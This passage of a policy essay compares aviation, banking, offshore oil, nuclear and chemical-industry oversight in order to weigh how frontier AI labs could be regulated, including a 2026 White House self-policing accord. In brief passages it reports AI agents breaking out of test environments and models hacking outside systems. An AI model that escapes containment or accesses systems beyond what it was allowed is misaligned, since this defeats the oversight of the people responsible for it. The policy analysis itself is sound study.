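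Both the airline and the supervisor had a duty to ground the aircraft. Instead, the supervisor encouraged Southwest to make a formal disclosure, which would spare it a penalty. Southwest did so on 19 March and stated that it was no longer breaking the rule, but some of the uninspected aircraft were still flying, which the supervisor knew and allowed.

On 22 March one of his inspectors saw a mechanic at Chicago's Midway airport repairing a crack in an aircraft that should have been grounded. Southwest finished its inspections the next day and found cracks in five aircraft. Between its first call to the supervisor and that day, the affected aircraft made 1,451 flights carrying about 145,000 people. The airline had flown 46 aircraft in breach of the order for up to nine months.

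No accident followed, but the disclosure had protected Southwest from a fine without removing the danger. Southwest responded by counseling its staff on reading safety orders properly and adding one employee. The supervisor accepted this and closed the case within weeks. The FAA didn't get a list of the affected aircraft until November, so for eight months it couldn't check whether Southwest had named them all.

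The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between Southwest and the local FAA office. Southwest had violated four safety orders eight times since December 2006, and the FAA had accepted five of the airline's disclosures of these violations. One official could accept and close a disclosure without a manager seeing it. The Southwest manager who handled disclosures had previously worked for the FAA under the same supervisor, and had moved from the FAA to Southwest in two weeks.

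The local office also had not reviewed Southwest's system for following safety orders since 1999, and it was at least five years late on 21 key inspections. Inspectors therefore had little independent evidence to compare with what Southwest told them.

Two FAA inspectors exposed the case. One had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance as early as 2003. After he complained about the supervisor, someone filed a vague, anonymous complaint against him, and the FAA took him off his oversight duties for five months while it investigated. The complaint was never substantiated. By April 2007, an internal review had found the supervisor complicit, but the FAA only moved him to another office and took no action against the airline until November.

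The FAA then proposed a fine of more than $10 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. The agency also decided to require senior airline officials to make disclosures, according to Defense Daily's *Public Airing of Southwest Maintenance Lapses*. The inspector general asked the FAA to change the programme rather than abolish it. He wanted a second official to review each disclosure, and inspectors to confirm that an airline had fixed the cause of a problem before they accepted another report of it. The FAA agreed to these changes but refused to rotate its supervisors, and only partly accepted a proposal for an independent body to investigate its employees' safety concerns.

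We can't infer from this case how often disclosure programmes fail in this way, since it came to light only because two inspectors persisted. There is also evidence in the programmes' favour. Russell Mills and Dorit Rubinstein Reiss studied the FAA's voluntary programmes in *Secondary Learning and the Unintended Benefits of Collaborative Mechanisms* (2014) and argued that airlines and officials learned more from working together than the programmes were designed to teach them. This is a benefit, but a regulator still needs to check that aircraft are on the ground when an airline says they are.

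### The FAA's 2015 policy and its auditors

In 2015 the FAA applied a similar approach to violations that its own inspectors find. Under its "compliance philosophy", an inspector who finds an honest mistake or a flawed procedure should usually respond with advice, training or an agreed correction. Legal penalties are mainly for firms and people who break rules deliberately or recklessly, or who are unwilling or unable to comply. The policy resembles the lower levels of the enforcement pyramid, and it depends on inspectors correctly judging who is willing to comply.

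The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the policy in 2020. It found that FAA offices were using more of these informal corrections and fewer penalties, but that the agency had not evaluated whether the change had improved safety and had no single office responsible for overseeing the policy. It recommended that the FAA evaluate the effect on safety and make one office responsible for oversight. An increase in informal corrections could mean that inspectors are solving problems faster, or that they are excusing conduct they would once have punished.

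A 2021 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general gave stronger grounds for concern. In 171 of 185 sampled cases of maintenance violations at American Airlines, FAA inspectors had accepted an explanation from the airline that did not identify the true cause. Southwest's 2007 promise to counsel its staff had the same flaw.

The FAA's oversight of Southwest was in trouble again by February 2020, when an audit found that the agency had not effectively overseen how the airline managed safety risks. The FAA accepted the findings. The audit recommended that the FAA make sure 88 used aircraft bought by Southwest met American standards. It also recommended that the agency write guidance on how to evaluate an airline's safety culture, according to AVweb's *DOT*. Inspectors had already been judging safety culture for years under a policy that relied on their judgments. Southwest said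 any suggestion that it tolerated lower standards was unfounded, according to Fronteras Desk's *FAA Inspector General Issues Report Critical Of FAA, Southwest Airlines*.

### How frontier labs differ

Aviation's reporting systems work partly because flights are so alike. Thousands of crews use the same charts, runways and aircraft, so one crew's report of a near miss can protect the next crew that flies the same approach. A frontier lab, by contrast, may run a model with new abilities in a setting that no other lab has used. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that for AI agents, which choose their own steps and tools, the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. One of the open research questions it lists is how to tell whether an incident would happen elsewhere.

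Some AI failures do repeat, though, as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did in 2026. A lab that had heard about one such case could have checked its own test environments. Sharing near misses would help most with failures like these, which come from how labs set up and contain their models.

Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI labs. A pilot who strays into Monterey's airspace is one of thousands of people who file reports each month, and NASA can remove the airport's name without making the account useless. There are only a few frontier labs, so a description of an unusual failure in an unreleased model could identify the lab, and perhaps the team, even without names.

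The FAA's waiver would also offer little to a lab's employees. A pilot reports partly to protect a licence that the government can suspend, but AI researchers don't need a licence. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs or being sued over confidential information. A regulator's promise not to fine them would address neither fear, though the EU's ban on retaliation by employers does address the fear of losing their jobs.

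People outside the labs could also report AI incidents. Wei and Heim note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, and that users and companies along the supply chain may each know about different AI incidents. Once a model is on the market, their reports could show where it fails in ordinary use. Before release, though, almost everyone who could report a near miss works for the lab or tests the model under contract with it.

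## When does closeness to industry weaken oversight?

The Southwest disclosures went wrong partly because the FAA supervisor judging them was too close to the airline. Writers on regulation usually call this danger regulatory capture. Its best-known theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally get the regulation they want. A rule that raises prices slightly for millions of customers can be very profitable for a few firms, so the firms lobby hard for it while most customers never hear of it. Stigler was mainly interested in rules that keep competitors out. He noted that the board licensing American airlines had not approved a new major carrier since 1938.

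Capture can also weaken regulation. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), call this "corrosive" capture. In the same book, the law professor James Kwak describes how officials can absorb an industry's outlook without bribes or promises of jobs, because they admire its people, share their background or rarely talk to anyone else.

Carpenter and Moss also think that critics diagnose capture too quickly. To prove capture, a critic would have to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry worked to bring this about. An agency can fail badly even when the evidence doesn't meet that standard, as the next three cases show.

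### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying a new aircraft. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

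Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speed and to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key FAA engineers said they did not, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots needed. Those officials had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

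The House of Representatives' transportation committee's September 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test and did not tell the agency, though no rule clearly required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

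An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical, concluding in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was an effective system. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once per event. It admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them the following year, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the earlier change to the system.

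Whoever was to blame, the FAA depended on Boeing to learn what the system did. An agency can choose to examine a risky system itself only if it knows the system has become risky. When Congress reformed aircraft certification in December 2020, it kept delegation but required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf.

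### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners can see much of what a bank knows about itself, so the information gap was far smaller at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank took deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

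The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank in seven weeks, using staff who had not supervised the bank. The bank had 31 open findings, or formal notices to fix a problem, about three times as many as similar banks had. The oldest dated from June 2019. Yet the Federal Reserve had rated the bank's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, and its liquidity, meaning its ability to meet withdrawals, strong.

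Supervisors were slow to act on what they found:

- In late 2021 they considered rating the bank's governance deficient, but decided they lacked support for it because an earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months before. They issued the lower rating in August 2022, after a six-month extension.
- They then spent more than seven months drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to repairs. It was still a draft when the bank failed.
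- They had told the bank in 2021 to expect a similar agreement about its computer systems, but dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure blamed the bank's directors and managers first, but also a 2019 rule that loosened requirements for banks of its size and a "less assertive supervisory approach" under Randal Quarles, the Fed's vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. No written policy required this, so the claim rests mainly on interviews.

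Quarles rejected it. According to Kitco's *US Fed points finger at Trump-era rollback for SVB demise* (2023), he said the review cited "no evidence at all" that supervisory policy had gone astray. He told American Banker that he had asked supervisors to focus on what really mattered and be more assertive about it.

The findings partly support him. Of the 31, six concerned liquidity, one interest rates, and about a dozen computer systems and data security. However, in 2020, 2021 and 2022 supervisors noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, and they did not issue a finding until November 2022. A regulator that wanted its staff to focus on essentials should have pushed for that finding sooner.

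The law firm Davis Polk stressed that the Fed's inspector general, who published a separate review in September 2023, did not blame a less assertive culture. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), noted that both reviews blamed the 2019 rule. These points are compatible because the rule concerns strictness and the culture concerns enforcement style.

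The senators were objecting to a new review that Michelle Bowman had commissioned for the Fed from a consulting firm with ties to Quarles. Bowman had voted for the 2019 rule and now holds Quarles's old post. When she presented the first results in September 2026, she said supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before the collapse (*Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure*, 2026). *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes those results as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. So people who disagree about Quarles still largely agree that supervisors saw serious problems and did too little about them.

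### Norwegian offshore oil

Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), now the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, chose to rely on dialogue and trust. Oil companies are responsible for their own safety, and the agency mainly checks whether their management systems work. *Investigation of the PSA's follow-up of health, safety and environment* (2019), by the Office of the Auditor General of Norway, examined how this worked at four sites between 2013 and 2017.

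One was Goliat, an oil platform that the Italian company Eni operated in the Barents Sea. Inspectors repeatedly found that Eni had not properly controlled ignition sources, such as electrical equipment that could set fire to leaking gas. Eni reported that it had fixed the faults when it had not. In January 2016 the agency allowed production to start on condition that Eni finish the remaining work, but never checked that it had. Equinor, the Norwegian company that owned a share of the platform, had reviewed Eni's preparations and found great uncertainty about how much work remained, but the agency did not ask for its report. The agency ordered Eni to stop production only in autumn 2017, after someone reported concerns about the electrical system.

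Equinor had similar problems at its own sites. Five serious incidents between 2004 and 2016 had many of the same underlying causes, and the agency had ordered the company to address those causes. At the Mongstad refinery, the agency knew about recurring gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog, but its 2016 maintenance audit looked only at the management system, not at the plant itself. A serious gas leak followed later that year.

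The agency could fine companies, but it never did in the period the auditors studied, and it suspended operations only once. The auditors still found that it generally followed up well on accidents and on workers' reports of concern.

The labour minister replied that the four sites were unusually demanding and did not represent the agency's work as a whole. She defended trust as a way of making companies clearly responsible, and argued that using sanctions sparingly leaves room for a stronger signal when trust fails. But she accepted that the agency might sometimes need to be clearer in using sanctions. The Office of the Auditor General of Norway answered that it had chosen sites that needed close attention, and that the agency had already been watching them more closely than usual. It added that Equinor, which was involved in three of the four cases, ran more than 70% of Norway's petroleum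 activity.

Because of how the auditors chose their sites, we can't infer how often trust failed elsewhere. But the minister's reply doesn't fully answer the auditors, since a sanction held in reserve is meant for difficult cases like these. Anne Myhrvold, the agency's head, called the criticism "tough to read" in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Honestly speaking*. According to the Petroleum Safety Authority, she said work on most of the points had begun the previous year.

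### Three tests

None of these regulators failed simply because its officials were polite to companies or met with them often. The cases suggest three questions to ask about a cooperative regulator.

**Can the regulator check what the company says?** The Norwegian agency could visit a platform but often relied on meetings and letters. The FAA could have tested MCAS more thoroughly, but its key engineers didn't know they needed to. Besides the right to inspect, officials need to hear about important changes and to inspect often enough that a false claim is risky. At Goliat, for instance, an inspector could have checked a few of the faults that Eni said it had fixed.

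**Does a broken promise lead to a heavier sanction?** Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors largely pass the first test and fail this one. Each new finding looked like action, but the bank could leave it open for years with little consequence. A simple measure is how many of a firm's overdue repairs have led to a heavier sanction. If none have over several years, the regulator has in effect given the firm a permanent exemption.

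Outsiders can catch weak oversight earlier if they can see the record. The Fed normally keeps its supervisory findings confidential, and it published its findings on the bank only after the bank failed. Congress obtained most of the evidence about MCAS after the crashes. Norway did better because its auditors could examine the agency's files and criticise it before a major disaster happened.

Full publicity can be harmful, since news that a bank is short of cash could cause a run. But the outsider doesn't have to be the public. Ayres and Braithwaite suggested in the early 1990s that public-interest groups should see what the regulator sees and take part in its negotiations with firms. An auditor or a parliamentary committee with access to confidential files could provide some of the same scrutiny. The outsider must have its own source of information. For years, Norway's labour ministry judged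 the agency's effectiveness partly by what oil companies told the agency at annual meetings.

### Capture or lack of capacity?

A regulator can fail all three tests because it lacks staff or expertise. Hiring more inspectors may help in that case, but it won't help much if their managers don't want them to find anything.

The Federal Reserve cut its scheduled hours of supervision at Silicon Valley Bank by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020 while the bank grew rapidly, partly because of the pandemic. Its examiners often came from teams that dealt with smaller banks. In 2021 the Fed approved an expansion of the team from about eight people to 20, and the new team soon identified serious weaknesses, but sanctions still came slowly. Lack of staff and experience can explain why supervisors found the problems late, but not why they were slow to act on them.

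That doesn't prove capture, and the review found no evidence of unethical behaviour by supervisors. The bank's chief executive had urged Congress in 2015 to relax the rules for banks of its size, but he did so openly, and Congress could have refused. Much of the delay came from the number of officials who had to agree before the Fed could act.

One sign that closeness to industry has weakened oversight is that an agency's mistakes tend to favour the companies it regulates. An agency that is merely overstretched should be slow at everything, including the approvals that companies want. At Goliat, the regulator allowed production to start before the platform was ready but took years to impose a serious sanction, and both mistakes favoured the company. This could suggest improper influence, but an honest official who trusts a company too much would make the same mistakes, and the auditors described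 excessive trust rather than improper influence.

Stronger evidence of capture comes from cases where an agency's own experts find a problem and their managers side with the company. The House committee described such a dispute over the 737 MAX. Several FAA specialists wanted better protection for the rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, but FAA managers accepted Boeing's argument that the change was impractical. The managers might have been right about the engineering, but a lack of expertise in the agency doesn't explain their decision. If managers overrule their experts repeatedly, and nearly always in the company's favour, capture becomes a much better explanation.

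### Are the labs trying to capture their regulator?

Frontier labs have asked governments to regulate them, which can look like responsibility or an attempt to capture the regulator. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan. All three wanted independent experts to test the most capable models before release, and a single body to set standards and restrict dangerous models, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and an exemption from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back.

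Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, responded on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). In his view, they want barriers that protect them from new competitors. He did not name Anthropic and said this was his personal opinion. He later said that incumbents could most easily protect themselves by getting Washington to build "a wall and a moat" around their technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026).

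This is Stigler's theory applied to AI, and its economics are sound. Suppose a mandatory safety assessment costs $10 million per model. It would add 0.5% to the costs of a lab that spends $2 billion on a model, but 50% to the costs of a start-up that spends $20 million. Large labs also already have lawyers, security teams and contacts in Washington.

Rules can exempt small developers. The three plans cover only the most powerful models, and California's law reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such exemptions weaken Ferguson's argument but don't remove it, because a growing company meets the full cost just as it starts to threaten the leaders. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors described a similar "cliff effect" when the bank passed $100 billion in assets. Governments can reduce this effect by phasing in requirements, but the bank's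 case also shows that a long transition can be dangerous when a firm is growing quickly.

Another reply rests on Ferguson's own view of the market. In August he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the greater risks to competition were in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If a newcomer needs billions of dollars of chips to compete with the leading labs, a $10 million assessment adds little to its costs.

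A self-interested motive also doesn't make a rule bad. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the laws removed their legal competition. Since both groups wanted the same laws, we have to judge the laws by their effects. Amodei's proposed agency could block his own company's releases, which would be a strange thing to want if he cared only about profit, though less strange if he expected the agency to be friendly.

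Opposing new regulation isn't neutral either, because without new rules the largest companies keep control of how they test and what they reveal. Ferguson has long argued against broad, early regulation of AI, as Tech Policy Press reported, so his suspicion of the labs' motives fits a view he already held. Lina Khan, who preceded him as chair and was also a prominent critic of large technology companies, reached the opposite conclusion. In October she called the industry's self-regulation "a proven failure" and asked Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

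Ferguson's argument is strongest against the antitrust exemption. The labs that would agree to slow down are the leading ones, and an agreement could preserve their positions and keep prices high. But competition is part of why a lab would find it hard to slow down alone, so banning all coordination has a drawback too. An exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only specific safety measures, expired after a set time, and let officials attend the meetings and publish what the labs agreed.

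A government can require safety testing without letting competitors make agreements with each other. The risk is that the labs write the tests themselves, or that the agency has to hire most of its experts from them. The regulator could then be expensive for newcomers and lenient with the companies that helped design its tests. Paying salaries that attract experts from universities and other industries would reduce that risk, as would letting smaller developers and independent researchers challenge a proposed test before it becomes mandatory.

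## Can an industry police itself?

An industry that wants to avoid stricter government rules sometimes sets up its own body to check its members. The owners of American nuclear plants did this after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and chemical companies did so after a gas leak at Bhopal in 1984. Nuclear plants became much safer, and their scheme probably helped, but members of the chemical scheme cut their pollution more slowly than companies outside it. In September 2026 six AI companies promised the White House that they would police themselves.

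### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Operators at Davis-Besse in Ohio had made the same mistake with the same kind of valve 18 months earlier, when their reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. As with the crew of TWA Flight 514, nobody had warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

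The utilities that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and all of them joined. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it works and takes its title from the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close every plant, even the well-run ones.

About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people, including experienced staff on loan from other utilities, to each plant for two weeks. They watch people at work in the control room and the maintenance shop, compare what they see with the industry's best practice rather than the legal minimum, and go through the findings with the plant's managers. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

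INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but once a year its president shows them, by plant name, to a closed meeting of the utilities' chief executives. Rees found that executives hated to appear near the bottom. A poor rating also costs money. The utilities buy much of their property insurance from a company they own together, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute, up to a maximum of more than $100 million per reactor, if damage claims from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own insurance.

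The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, can read reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) but keeps them from the public. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission withhold safety reports that a campaign group wanted to see, partly because INPO had provided them voluntarily and might stop if they were released.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The following January, INPO's president told the utility's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO owes much of its authority to the NRC, because a utility that ignores INPO knows it may next face a regulator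 that can close its plant.

American reactors became safer by the usual measures. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, and one or none a year by the late 1990s. The NRC's count of "significant events" fell from more than two per reactor in 1985 to about 0.1 by around the same time.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans after the accident, and stationed inspectors at every plant. Utilities also had a financial reason to improve, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman studied plants whose new owners kept more of the profit from steady operation, and found that safety did not get worse and may have improved. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare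 them with.

INPO can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had built up over years without INPO's reviewers or the NRC's inspectors catching it.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry association started a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and its American counterpart made participation a condition of membership in 1988. Companies agreed to follow codes on subjects such as preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and talking to people who lived near their plants.

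At first, each company assessed its own progress. The American association did not inspect the companies, publish their individual results or punish those that fell behind.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used legally required reports of toxic releases from more than 3,000 American plants between 1987 and 1996, and adjusted for the chemicals' toxicity and each plant's size and line of business. Heavier polluters were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

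The tendency of worse companies to join doesn't easily explain this, because a dirty plant should have more cheap improvements available. King and Lenox think some members used the programme's good name to hide how little they were doing. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, also found poor performance among members, whose plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than statistically similar plants outside the programme.

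The same two researchers then studied accidents and found the opposite. They estimated that membership cut accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, a fall of more than two-thirds. This may be because an explosion wrecks a company's own equipment, while legal emissions mostly harm other people. If so, an industry scheme without penalties may help companies avoid failures that would hurt them, but do much less to prevent harm to outsiders. The accident finding comes from only one study and needs repeating.

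The American association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s, so the two pollution studies describe the scheme in its original form.

### Why the results differed

INPO sends outsiders to inspect a plant, and a bad report has consequences. Responsible Care originally had neither outside inspections nor penalties. Evidence from other industries suggests that penalties affect who joins a programme as well as how members behave. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), by Lenox and Jennifer Nash, compared four trade-association programmes and found that Responsible Care attracted its industry's heavier polluters, while a forestry programme that expelled members for failing to meet its standards did not.

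But the two industries were also already different. When INPO started, most utilities had a local monopoly, and state regulators generally let them recover the cost of safety work from their customers. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by helping one in Pennsylvania. Chemical companies compete, so a company that spends more on cleaner production than its rivals may lose sales. There were also only about 55 nuclear utilities, few enough for their chief executives to know each other. With only two schemes to compare and this many differences, we can't tell how much INPO's rules would achieve in an industry as competitive as frontier AI.

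### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX), Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four steps that companies training frontier models agreed to take:

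1. Run internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
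4. Have an independent committee of the board receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text allows for legislation only in one vague line, which suggests that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into laws, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to.

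The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". He argued that the companies would be "policing each other" because their businesses were at stake, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a positive step in many ways but thought it left important questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs would reduce the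 risks.

A new body, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for oversight. It is so named because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

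Clayton's group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its job includes reviewing how companies report hacks, data leaks and other security incidents, according to *美国国家情报总监出任白宫AI事务主管* (2026), Xinhua's summary of a Wall Street Journal article. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to assess three areas of risk, including the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Sacks co-chairs that council, so an official who has already praised the companies will help judge how serious the risks are.

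The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the group met the six companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies face no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

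### How the accord compares

| | INPO | Responsible Care at first | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks** | A team that includes staff from other plants | The company itself | The company, and an auditor it hires |
| **Who sees the results** | Every chief executive; the NRC may read them | The association | The company's own board |
| **Cost of a bad result** | Higher premiums and embarrassment among peers | None | None specified |
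| **Government power behind it** | The NRC can shut a plant | None tied to the scheme | None tied to the accord |
| **Competition between members** | Little | Strong | Very strong |

The outside auditor is the accord's main advantage over the original Responsible Care. But each lab chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who writes a harsh report risks losing a client. INPO avoids this because all the utilities fund it and none can replace it with a gentler reviewer. The accord also has no rules about who may act as an auditor or how thorough an audit must be. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by a commercial auditor with an interest in the matter, rightly argues that such rules would also keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

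The board committee could help if executives ignore their own staff, because an internal team that reports to independent directors can bypass those executives. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But directors have a duty to shareholders, and they may not see a safety failure that mainly hurts outsiders as urgent. The Responsible Care studies suggest the same weakness.

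Nothing in the published commitments would let the labs police each other in the way Trump described. No lab has to show its audit to the other five, so the labs have no equivalent of the meeting where INPO's president displays the ratings. The regular meetings on standards could become one if the companies agreed to compare results as well as rules.

The labs share some of the utilities' fear of a rival's accident. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Xinhua cites, three-quarters of Americans worried that AI companies were not doing enough to prevent serious harm, and a disaster at one lab would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But a smaller failure may simply send customers to a competitor, whereas a utility in 1979 could not win customers from Three Mile Island.

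The government's role is also much weaker than the NRC's. The Commerce Department showed in June that it can take a model off the market, but it has not linked that power to the accord, so a lab with a terrible audit faces no greater threat than a lab with a good one. Ferguson's commission may have more leverage, since its power over deceptive business practices might cover a company that publicly promises an independent audit and doesn't carry one out. Nobody has tested that argument in court, and it is unclear whether the commission's investigation of AI companies, reported the day after the signing, will take it up.

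By these comparisons, the accord is closer to the original Responsible Care than to INPO. But it is only a few months old, and none of its deadlines had arrived by early December. INPO took years to win its authority over the utilities.

### What the labs already share

The labs have another organisation that could do some of INPO's work, a non-profit called the Frontier Model Forum. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that they had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Felstead notes that very little is public about how this works, so outsiders can't tell whether a lab has ever used it to warn the others about a near miss. Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign the accord, and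 two companies that did, xAI and Nvidia, are missing from Felstead's list.

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results, the nearest that frontier labs have come to an INPO review. But a tester who can only query a finished model learns much less than a visitor who spends two weeks watching people work. A lab would be reluctant to give a rival's engineers that access, because they would also see its trade secrets. It would more readily accept a permanent staff who worked for neither company.

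Felstead is mainly concerned that fear of antitrust law keeps labs from working together, and he notes that Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what the law allows. He suggests legal protection for some kinds of cooperation, such as sharing reports of incidents and near misses or agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. A competitor would learn little about prices or products from an account of how an agent escaped its test environment, so a government could protect the exchange of incident reports without settling the dispute over an agreed slowdown.

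### Three plans for a stronger body

In 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published plans that would each add something the accord lacks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the plans with three existing regulators.

Amodei wants a federal agency, patterned on the FAA, that could block model releases from its first day. This would supply the missing penalty, and labs could not opt out. But the agency would still depend on what labs told it, as the FAA depended on what Boeing told it about the 737 MAX, and the power to block releases would not by itself cover models that labs use only internally.

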